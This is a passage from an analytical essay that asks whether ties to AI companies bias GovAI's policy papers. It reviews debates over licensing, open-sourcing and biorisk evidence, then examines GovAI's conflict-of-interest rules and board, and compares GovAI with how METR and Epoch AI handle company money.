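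The companies disagreed about licensing. About two months before the paper came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. That June, Google told the US government that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anderljung and colleagues took no position on whether a new or existing agency should do the job. Their openness to licences was close to OpenAI's request. Google had reason to be less pleased, although two of its employees were co-authors.

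### Does licensing protect the incumbents?

The fullest early criticism of the paper is *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems. Howard points out that many of the paper's authors have connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. Most of his argument does not depend on these connections.

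Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore, he says, let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people inside those companies will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to control them. Others will then try to steal the model or pay to train their own, which Howard thought might cost about $100 million. Companies will also have a strong incentive to capture the licensing board, because it will decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

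He accepts that the harm would be tolerable if AI progress levelled off. At worst, the rules would then be unnecessary and cause some regulatory capture in one valuable industry. His objection gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, and very powerful AI is the paper's concern. He would rather regulate risky uses of AI, make people disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, protect that infrastructure and encourage open-source development.

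Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators have enough expertise. They also warned that rules based on industry expertise may be "biased towards pro-industry positions". They proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, action against companies that abuse a dominant position, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated.

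They also suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, an amount that would have cost about $100 million or more at 2023 prices. The exemption would protect universities and small firms, but not a challenger trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would have to cross the threshold to compete. If compliance cost $10 million, it would add 10% to the cost of a challenger's $100 million model but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model. Subsidies could remove that difference, but they wouldn't help a challenger that waits a year for a licence while its rivals sell their products.

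The proposed remedies also don't address Howard's main point. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to support wide access to low-risk systems, but Howard is worried about who controls the high-risk ones. Their remedy would be satisfied if everyone had a safe chatbot and three companies had something much more powerful, which is the outcome he fears.

The weakest part of Howard's alternative is his claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally first. Regulating only public uses would address neither risk. But they admit that their approach relies on frontier models remaining expensive. If millions of people could afford to train one, Anderljung and colleagues would put more effort into regulating uses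 and defending against dangerous ones, which is much closer to Howard's position.

I think Howard is right that licensing could favour incumbents, but this doesn't show that company employees put it in the paper to gain an advantage. Licensing would also let a government stop OpenAI from releasing its most valuable product. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe could have written the same proposal as someone who wanted to block competitors.

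Howard's article began as a "red team" review, in which a critic deliberately looks for weaknesses. Leung and Anderljung agreed to the review and sent him drafts before publication. Shavit helped him strengthen his criticism of a paper that Shavit himself had co-written, and Clark also commented on the article. Although they kept the option of licensing, this openness counts in their favour, because people trying to hide a benefit to the industry from the public would probably not have invited Howard to read the drafts.

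### Two other projects with company authors

Companies had a larger part in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Toby Shevlane, the lead author, and Dafoe. Two worked at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and two at GovAI, so this was mainly a DeepMind paper with help from GovAI. It shares seven authors with *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the two papers aren't independent opinions.

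Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They say a developer should delay or pause training if the results are alarming, so they advise companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date. This is quite demanding advice from company employees, but the developer would make most of these decisions itself. They mention approval from an outside auditor or regulator only as something that a more mature system "could require".

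They also leave out harms that depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them. This is a sensible limit for a paper about testing. But some of the excluded harms come from the companies' own size and power, and a research agenda made only of such papers would hardly address them.

GovAI's work on jobs with OpenAI authors raises a different concern, because it doesn't recommend any rules that a company might favor or oppose. *GPTs are GPTs*, first published in 2023, estimated which jobs involve tasks that language models could help people do much faster. Two of its four authors, Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, worked at OpenAI, and a third, Sam Manning, later joined GovAI. In a 2025 follow-up, all four and Benjamin Labaschin extended the estimates to companies. According to GovAI, American firms have on average 17%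 of their workforce's tasks exposed to language models directly, and 47% if they partly build the models into their software.

These figures could help OpenAI sell its products, since the researchers suggest that integration may bring large productivity gains. They could equally frighten workers and lead to calls for regulation. Any bias from the company tie would probably be in technical choices, such as what counts as "exposed" or how much software integration to assume. Other economists could test for it by repeating the estimates with their own definitions.

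### A convenient conclusion without company authors

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. It may be the paper that suited the leading companies best, though none of its 22 authors lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. Twelve list GovAI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already kept their best models closed, so they could have followed this advice without changing anything. The burden would fall on companies and volunteers who release models for anyone to download, including Meta. Closed companies might also gain customers if governments restricted their open rivals. Checking only for company co-authors would not have revealed these effects.

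Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, the first with OpenAI and DeepMind staff and the second without company staff. In the first, they wrote that it may be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that release is safe, and they reached much the same view in the second. The company co-authors therefore probably didn't cause this recommendation, although everyone involved could already have shared the same assumptions.

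### The dispute over the biological evidence

The paper's critics concentrated on its evidence that open models could help someone make a biological weapon. The best-known criticism came from 1a3orn, an anonymous technology and science blogger. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) followed the paper's citations on biological risk and concluded that none provided good evidence for restricting open models. Several AI researchers shared the post, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

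1a3orn said evidence should show both that a language model gives people information they couldn't easily find elsewhere and that a lack of information is a large part of what stops them from making a weapon. If the main obstacle is growing and handling the pathogen in a laboratory, a better source of information adds little danger.

In the most important study cited, researchers asked students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four suitable pathogens and described ways to obtain them. But no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbots made it easier. Other cited papers made more cautious claims than readers might expect. One called it an open question whether language models teach dangerous topics better than search engines do.

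The paper had no company authors, but some of its evidence came from the companies themselves. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and that unprotected models could help bad actors somewhat, but it published only its conclusions, so outsiders couldn't check them. 1a3orn also found that the paper overstated one of its sources. The paper claimed that GPT-4 could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds", but OpenAI's document, as 1a3orn read it, mentioned only compounds that were publicly available online.

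1a3orn then looked at who had paid for the research. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI, which employed two of the student experiment's authors, as well as the think tank behind another cited document and the writer of a third. One funder had supported most of the cited sources, though the footnotes could make them look independent. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted honest answers and overlooked the missing comparison groups, or might have wanted respectable footnotes for a policy it already favoured.

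In the replies to *Propaganda or Science*, several readers objected that the paper doesn't propose a ban on existing models. According to one of its footnotes, the paper makes no such proposal, and developers should assess a model's risks and be willing to keep it closed if the risks outweigh the benefits. 1a3orn accepted that the difference between current and future models deserved more attention, but argued that the paper uses claims about a distant future to support policies meant to start soon.

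A co-author of the paper accepted the criticism of the cited research and of how strongly the paper presented the case, but corrected 1a3orn's claim that policy experts had praised the paper. The people in question were its own co-authors, who had mostly said that they were pleased to have contributed. An author of a later experiment by SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, also accepted that research can't show that current open models increase the danger unless it compares them with search engines. The group still expected future models to increase it.

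A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the work, said the evidence may also be thin because researchers who know of realistic routes to a weapon keep them secret to avoid helping an attacker. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret information have to be especially careful with the reasoning they do show, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them.

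Other replies weakened the accusation against Open Philanthropy. Someone who spent 18 months at another organisation it funded could remember only one project that had come from the funder. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper that 1a3orn cites for the view that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making a weapon. A funder that wanted only one answer wouldn't have supported that institute, unless it failed to notice what researchers there wrote. One commenter suggested that the AI safety community's general interests explain the pattern better than the funder's wishes.

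In a separate discussion, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, a commenter thought effective altruists were ignoring the more important charge, that Open Philanthropy paid for poor science whether or not it meant to. I think that charge holds up against the replies. Nobody showed that the funder had dictated a conclusion, but the paper relied on weak evidence for a view popular among its writers' peers, which is how I would expect shared assumptions to bias research.

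GovAI's later work deals with some of these weaknesses. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate how much danger a model's capabilities add, a step that was missing in 2023. His main scenario implies about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, though protective measures could reduce the risk a lot. The report went through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, and Righetti states that the views are his own rather than GovAI's.

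GovAI researchers also proposed STREAM, a standard for how companies should report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. If companies followed it, outsiders could judge claims like Anthropic's. Another GovAI project found that language models had already reached abilities that experts hadn't expected until after 2030. The 2023 paper's concern about future models may therefore have been justified, but its footnotes are still weak evidence for it.

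### The papers that ask more of companies

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* in 2024. It gives outsiders seven criteria for judging a company's framework, each graded from A to F. A government could use it to compare companies' promises, which would make a company with a vague framework look bad.

Three of GovAI's 2025 papers go further, with ideas that would limit companies' freedom to judge their own safety. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines how independent reviewers could check whether companies keep their promises. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, to which GovAI staff contributed, is about letting outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI systems. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* questions weakening safeguards after a rival's release.

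Most of this work still starts from rules that companies wrote. A reviewer who checks compliance with a framework will pass a company that committed to very little and did it. Compliance reviews and the rubric work much better together, because the rubric is used to grade the commitments themselves. Even then, a bad grade has no legal force unless a government makes it binding.

GovAI has also continued to study binding regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists duties that a government could impose on frontier developers, beginning with risk assessments and safety and security measures. In 2025 GovAI researchers proposed a British regulator for advanced AI that would work from broad principles. It could respond quickly as the technology changes, but companies would have more room to argue about what a principle requires.

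GovAI seems more cautious about judging companies by name. The rubric provides a scale for others to use in grading, and GovAI's summaries of the three 2025 papers don't name any company. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, has published letter grades for leading AI companies since 2024. GovAI has the expertise to do the same, and the results would embarrass at least one company, so its caution here is a better sign of possible self-censorship than anything in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

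GovAI may also have innocent reasons for not grading frameworks in public. If it did, it could end up judging its own private advice, and companies might stop asking for that advice.

### The papers compared

| Paper | Who wrote it | Main recommendation | Who bears the burden | What companies wanted or did then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, on regulation | 7–9 of 24 authors worked for AI companies | Standards with government enforcement, perhaps licences | Frontier developers and their challengers | OpenAI wanted licensing, while Google preferred existing regulators |
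| Shevlane and colleagues, on testing | 13 of 21 at AI companies | Test for extreme risks and pause if necessary | Frontier developers, mostly at their own discretion | Some already tested for these risks |
| Follow-up to *GPTs are GPTs* | Two of five had worked on the original at OpenAI | None | Nobody | Higher estimates could help sales |
| Seger and colleagues, on open release | None at a frontier developer | Keep some future models closed | Open developers, such as Meta | The three leading companies already kept their best models closed |
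| *A Grading Rubric* | Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung | Let outsiders grade safety frameworks | Companies with weak frameworks | Companies wrote their own frameworks |
| *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* | GovAI researchers | Check independently whether companies comply | Companies with frameworks | Publishing a framework was voluntary |
| *In-House Evaluation* | GovAI staff and others | Let outsiders report flaws | General-purpose AI developers | Companies did most testing themselves |
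| *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* | GovAI researchers | Be wary of weakening safeguards to match rivals | Companies whose policies allow it | Some policies allowed it |

The papers with company authors don't consistently make lighter demands of companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* has many company authors and would give governments the strongest powers. The open-source paper, which has no authors at a frontier developer, would place the lightest demands on the three leading companies. The papers about outside checks are somewhat more consistent with the suspicion that company authors lead to lighter demands, since GovAI's own researchers produced most of them and all would reduce companies' discretion.

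A difference between the two groups of papers could come from when they were written rather than who wrote them. The papers with the most company authors come from 2023, when few companies had safety frameworks and outsiders had little to check. By 2025 many more frameworks existed, and any institute working on them would probably have started studying compliance.

### What a proper test would need

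Andreas Lundh and colleagues studied the effect of company money on medical research in a 2017 Cochrane review, which combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The usual checks for flaws in study design didn't explain the difference.

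This is good evidence that sponsorship can bias conclusions even in a field with strict methods, so the worry about GovAI deserves to be taken seriously. But the size of the effect can't be applied to GovAI, because it takes no company money, and its ties to companies might have a weaker or stronger effect than money would. Policy papers also have no equivalent of testing whether a drug beats a placebo.

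Lundh and colleagues needed many studies because an effect of this size is hard to detect in a few. Suppose that 60% of papers with company authors favour companies, compared with 45% of other papers. In a sample of five papers of each kind, we would expect three favourable papers in the first group and about two in the second. Classifying one paper differently could erase that gap, and anyone who already knew what the papers recommend could select ones that gave the result they wanted.

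A proper study would start with every paper GovAI has published, including the uncontroversial ones. For each paper, researchers would record the authors' employers at the time, who did the writing, who paid for the work, and which ties the paper disclosed. They would need to know who did the writing because a company employee who comments on a draft has less influence than one who writes half of it. They would also need to set rules in advance for cases like Hadfield's and Shavit's.

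Other researchers, without seeing the authors' names, would then judge whether each recommended measure is binding, who would pay for it, how much discretion it leaves companies and whether the paper criticises a company by name. Two people should code each paper separately, because whether it favours companies is a matter of opinion. The study would also need a separate judgement for each company, since the open-source paper, for example, favours OpenAI and harms Meta.

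The researchers would also need each company's public position from before the paper appeared. Otherwise, a company that adopted GovAI's idea afterwards would appear to have influenced the paper. Consultation responses and testimony to legislatures would provide many of these positions, although companies may ask for something different in private.

Finally, the study would need papers on the same topics and from the same years by groups with fewer company ties, including some groups with a different main funder. Papers that the same author wrote with and without company colleagues would be especially useful, since the author's general views would be fairly constant across them.

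## GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules and its board

Until someone runs a study like that, the best check on GovAI's ties is to examine how it handles them, through its published conflict-of-interest rules and the people who can overrule its director.

### The written policy

Ben Garfinkel signs off on GovAI's more important decisions, except those that a board should make. In its conflict-of-interest policy, GovAI asks all staff and affiliates to recuse themselves from a decision if they have a moderate or strong conflict. It also asks those with a strong conflict to withhold their opinions and anything else that could plausibly bias the decision.

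Withholding opinions is important because someone who skips the meeting about a paper can still influence the decision by telling colleagues beforehand that the paper is weak. GovAI is also right to include affiliates, since at least four of them work at Google DeepMind.

Two further rules cover donations. GovAI "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", and it refuses any donation that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. The second rule relies on GovAI's own judgement, even though GovAI has an interest in accepting the money. Ofer, who had objected to Allan Dafoe's dual role in 2021, raised this problem after the relaunch and suggested requiring every board member to approve money from outside the effective altruism movement. That requirement would not have covered GovAI's largest funder, which came from inside the movement.

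Ofer also wanted a lasting ban on company money, because the mere possibility of a future donation can create a conflict. GovAI had ruled out funding from "private companies", and ofer asked whether this covered publicly traded companies such as Alphabet. The present wording clearly does, but GovAI has kept the word "currently", so it could start taking company money at any time without breaking its rule.

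In its 2021 reply to ofer, GovAI said it was aiming for a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia. It also said that if it ever ranked AI companies by how responsible they were, anyone with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves from the decision. GovAI's annual reports list no such ranking.

### How the rules would have worked in 2022

In late 2022, Dafoe was GovAI's president, chaired its advisory board and led a governance team at DeepMind. If a GovAI researcher had drafted a paper then arguing that DeepMind tested its models too little before using them, the researcher would have been criticizing the president's employer.

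The rules handle the decision to publish well. Garfinkel would have made it, and Dafoe, who plainly had a strong conflict of interest, would have had to stay out of the decision and not comment on it.

The rules deal much less well with what happens before that decision. The researcher might have mentioned her idea to Dafoe over lunch, seen that he disliked it and picked another subject, or she might have guessed his reaction and never mentioned it. Nobody would have made a decision in either case, so nobody would have had to recuse themselves. The policy has no rule about how researchers choose topics. GovAI could at least keep a record of the proposals it turns down and why.

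The policy doesn't name the person who judges how strong a conflict is. Many cases are harder to judge than Dafoe's. Jonas Schuett, who led GovAI's work on risk management, had earlier interned on Google DeepMind's public policy team, according to GovAI. An old internship is probably a weak conflict, though it could be a moderate one if he still hoped to work there. If people judge their own conflicts, those most confident of their integrity may be the least likely to step aside. If Garfinkel judges them, in 2022 he would have been judging the conflicts of the chair of a board whose recommendations GovAI had committed to following.

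It is also unclear whether commenting on a draft counts as taking part in a decision. Dafoe might have known that the researcher had misunderstood DeepMind's tests. Read strictly, the policy would have barred him from saying so, and GovAI might have published a mistake. But if comments are allowed, he could have presented all his objections as factual corrections. GovAI could avoid both problems by sending the draft to DeepMind for comment and publishing the company's reply with the paper.

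In a similar case, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) thanks Dafoe in its acknowledgements. His comments may have improved the paper, but the thanks suggest that GovAI did not expect a senior DeepMind employee to withhold his opinions on research about regulating DeepMind.

If Garfinkel had referred the invented paper to the advisory board, conflicts of interest would also have arisen among the other four members. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were directors of OpenAI, which competed with DeepMind and might have welcomed the criticism. Without them, only Toby Ord and Ajeya Cotra would have been left, and Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy.

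Cotra had no obvious conflict over a paper about DeepMind, but she would have had a strong one over a paper about Open Philanthropy's grants or a decision to look for a different main funder. The policy asks "team members and affiliates" to recuse themselves, and it isn't clear that this included someone who only sat on the advisory board. GovAI may have expected Cotra to step aside anyway, but its policy has no specific rule for a funder's employee.

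The policy doesn't commit GovAI to publishing recusals. Readers of the finished paper would not have known whether Dafoe had recused himself, so they could not have credited GovAI if he had.

### Who could overrule the director

Until 2024, GovAI's board could only advise. Legal authority lay with the trustees of its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024) mentions that new legal entities might take over the aims of some projects after those projects left. GovAI moved to a new entity in 2024. As chair, Dafoe therefore had less formal power than his title suggests, but GovAI's commitment to follow the advisory board's recommendations made up for much of the difference.

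| Person | Main job | Adviser until 2024 | Director in early 2025 | Director in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Yes (chair) | No | No |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | Yes | No | No |
| Toby Ord | University of Oxford | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
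| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jeffrey Ding | George Washington University | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | No | Yes | Yes |

When GovAI left its fiscal sponsor, it turned its advisory board into a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Cotra left the board. In its report on 2024, GovAI thanked them for their service over the previous three years and gave no reason for their departure beyond the transition. They had the clearest conflicts of interest on the board, as Dafoe worked for a frontier developer and Cotra for GovAI's largest funder. GovAI may have wanted to remove those conflicts, but it is also possible that Dafoe, Cotra or their employers did not want the legal duties that directors have and advisers don't.

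Whatever the reason, the change was an improvement, because a Google DeepMind employee no longer chairs the body that oversees GovAI's director, and an employee of the main funder no longer sits on it.

GovAI says it vetted dozens of candidates before inviting Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of whom it already knew well. Ding, who studies how new technologies affect the balance of power between countries, was an affiliate at the 2022 relaunch. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who previously ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, co-wrote GovAI's 2023 paper on open-sourcing. They may be excellent directors, and their knowledge of the field can help them spot a bad paper, but they are less likely to challenge an assumption that the whole field shares than, say, a consumer-protection lawyer who has never worked on AI safety.

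Ord was still a director in GovAI's report on 2025 but is not on the November 2026 list, and GovAI hasn't said publicly why he left. According to GovAI, he also sat on the board of its British subsidiary with two GovAI employees, Markus Anderljung and Paul Harding. A board with two of its three members working for Garfinkel is not much of a check on him, but the American parent's board matters more.

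GovAI didn't always meet its 2021 aim for the board. In early 2025 academics held a majority, with three of the five seats (Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ord). After Ord left, they held two of four, or three of four if Toner's university research centre counts. An academic majority is fairly harmless, since universities have much less money at stake in AI rules than AI companies do.

The 2023 advisory board is a more serious case. Only Dafoe had his main job in industry, but Toner and McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, so three of the five advisers had a role at a frontier developer when *Frontier AI Regulation* came out that July. A seat on OpenAI's board was a weaker tie than a salary, because the board governed a nonprofit with a stated duty to humanity rather than to investors. But it still connected them to one of the companies that the paper proposed regulating.

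### What the removal of Sam Altman shows

On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

They confronted the best-known executive in the industry and lost their seats, which is good evidence that neither of them automatically defers to a powerful company. If Garfinkel wanted to publish something that would anger an AI company, they would probably fear the reaction less than most directors would.

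The evidence is mainly about OpenAI, though, and someone can be tough on Sam Altman, its chief executive, but too trusting of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If GovAI published a harsh paper about OpenAI's governance, the company could also allege bias against it, because two of GovAI's four directors tried to fire Altman in 2023. Even if their motives were entirely good, those two directors should stay out of any decision about such a paper.

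The episode also shows that a board's formal powers can have little practical effect. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but the company couldn't function without its staff. GovAI's directors could in principle overrule or replace Garfinkel, but if the staff and the largest funder both sided with him, the directors might prevail legally and still be unable to keep the institute running.

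### An out-of-date policy

In May 2026, GovAI's published policy still listed Effective Ventures as its fiscal sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its board, although GovAI had left Effective Ventures and Dafoe had left the board in 2024. Under the policy, all members of the advisory board were to become GovAI's trustees after independence, but two of the five left.

One error in the policy dates from before GovAI became independent. GovAI described its advisers as representatives of academia, philanthropy and the policy community, although their chair worked at DeepMind. In its report on 2023, GovAI described the same board as including industry. The omission may have been careless, but it matters because people read a conflict-of-interest policy to find out about company ties.

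The most likely explanation for the old text is neglect, since GovAI was growing fast and few people read such pages. GovAI says it strengthened its governance when it became independent, and it has since hired a general counsel, so it may well have newer rules that it hasn't published. Its American tax return could help show whether it does, because charities report there whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors must disclose their interests every year and how they enforce the policy.

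Even if internal rules guide staff, they can't reassure outsiders who haven't seen them. Readers of the May 2026 text could not learn from it who the directors were, that their decisions had become binding, or whether they had to recuse themselves. GovAI advises companies on how to write and follow their own safety policies, so it should find it easy to keep its conflict-of-interest policy current.

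### How METR and Epoch AI handle company money

METR, which tests AI companies' models and reviews their risk assessments, has stricter published rules than GovAI. METR says on its home page that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It also says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, can't take donations from employees of frontier companies, and discloses in its reports on companies any conflicts it could not remove.

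GovAI's policy leaves a gap on each of these points. It bans donations from companies but doesn't mention fees, so a consultancy fee would not break the rule as written, though nothing suggests that GovAI charges companies for its advice. The ban also doesn't cover companies' staff. An Anthropic employee who had become rich from the company's shares could offer GovAI a large sum, and GovAI would have to decide whether the gift threatened its independence. GovAI also has no published rule like METR's on disclosing conflicts in the work itself, although some of its papers disclose them well.

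METR has a greater need for such rules because it publishes judgements about named companies, which GovAI rarely does. But GovAI gives companies private feedback on their safety frameworks, and outsiders are even less able to account for a conflict of interest in private advice than in published judgements.

Refusing company money makes hiring harder. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that judging companies' increasingly complex safety arguments takes staff who might otherwise work at those companies, so METR has to compete with them for talent. GovAI appears to have the same problem, since it has lost staff to Anthropic. METR does accept free use of companies' models, which it needs for its tests and which a company could withdraw. GovAI similarly depends on companies' willingness to show it unpublished drafts.

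METR's donors are also more varied. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, along with two that also fund GovAI, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving as a donor, though its list is incomplete. METR now employs Cotra, the former Open Philanthropy officer on GovAI's advisory board.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, was criticized for hiding that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch built to test AI models. The funding became known after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained publicly that the mathematicians who contributed had been "kept in the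 dark".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder or revealing that OpenAI could see much of the problem set. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder and promised, though not as a formal rule, that it would try to tell contributors at the outset about funding, data access and intended uses.

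The secrecy did more damage than the money itself, because people saw OpenAI's impressive score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test. Good tests are expensive, and Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI. Epoch takes no position on AI policy and doesn't lobby, so companies have one less reason to influence it, but a test result can be as valuable to them as a friendly policy paper.

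GovAI's ban on company donations might not have prevented a deal like this, since OpenAI was paying for commissioned work. A better safeguard would be a rule against signing any contract that hides who paid for a piece of research. GovAI could apply the same principle to its anonymous donors. It presumably knows who they are, but outsiders can't check whether any of them works for an AI company.
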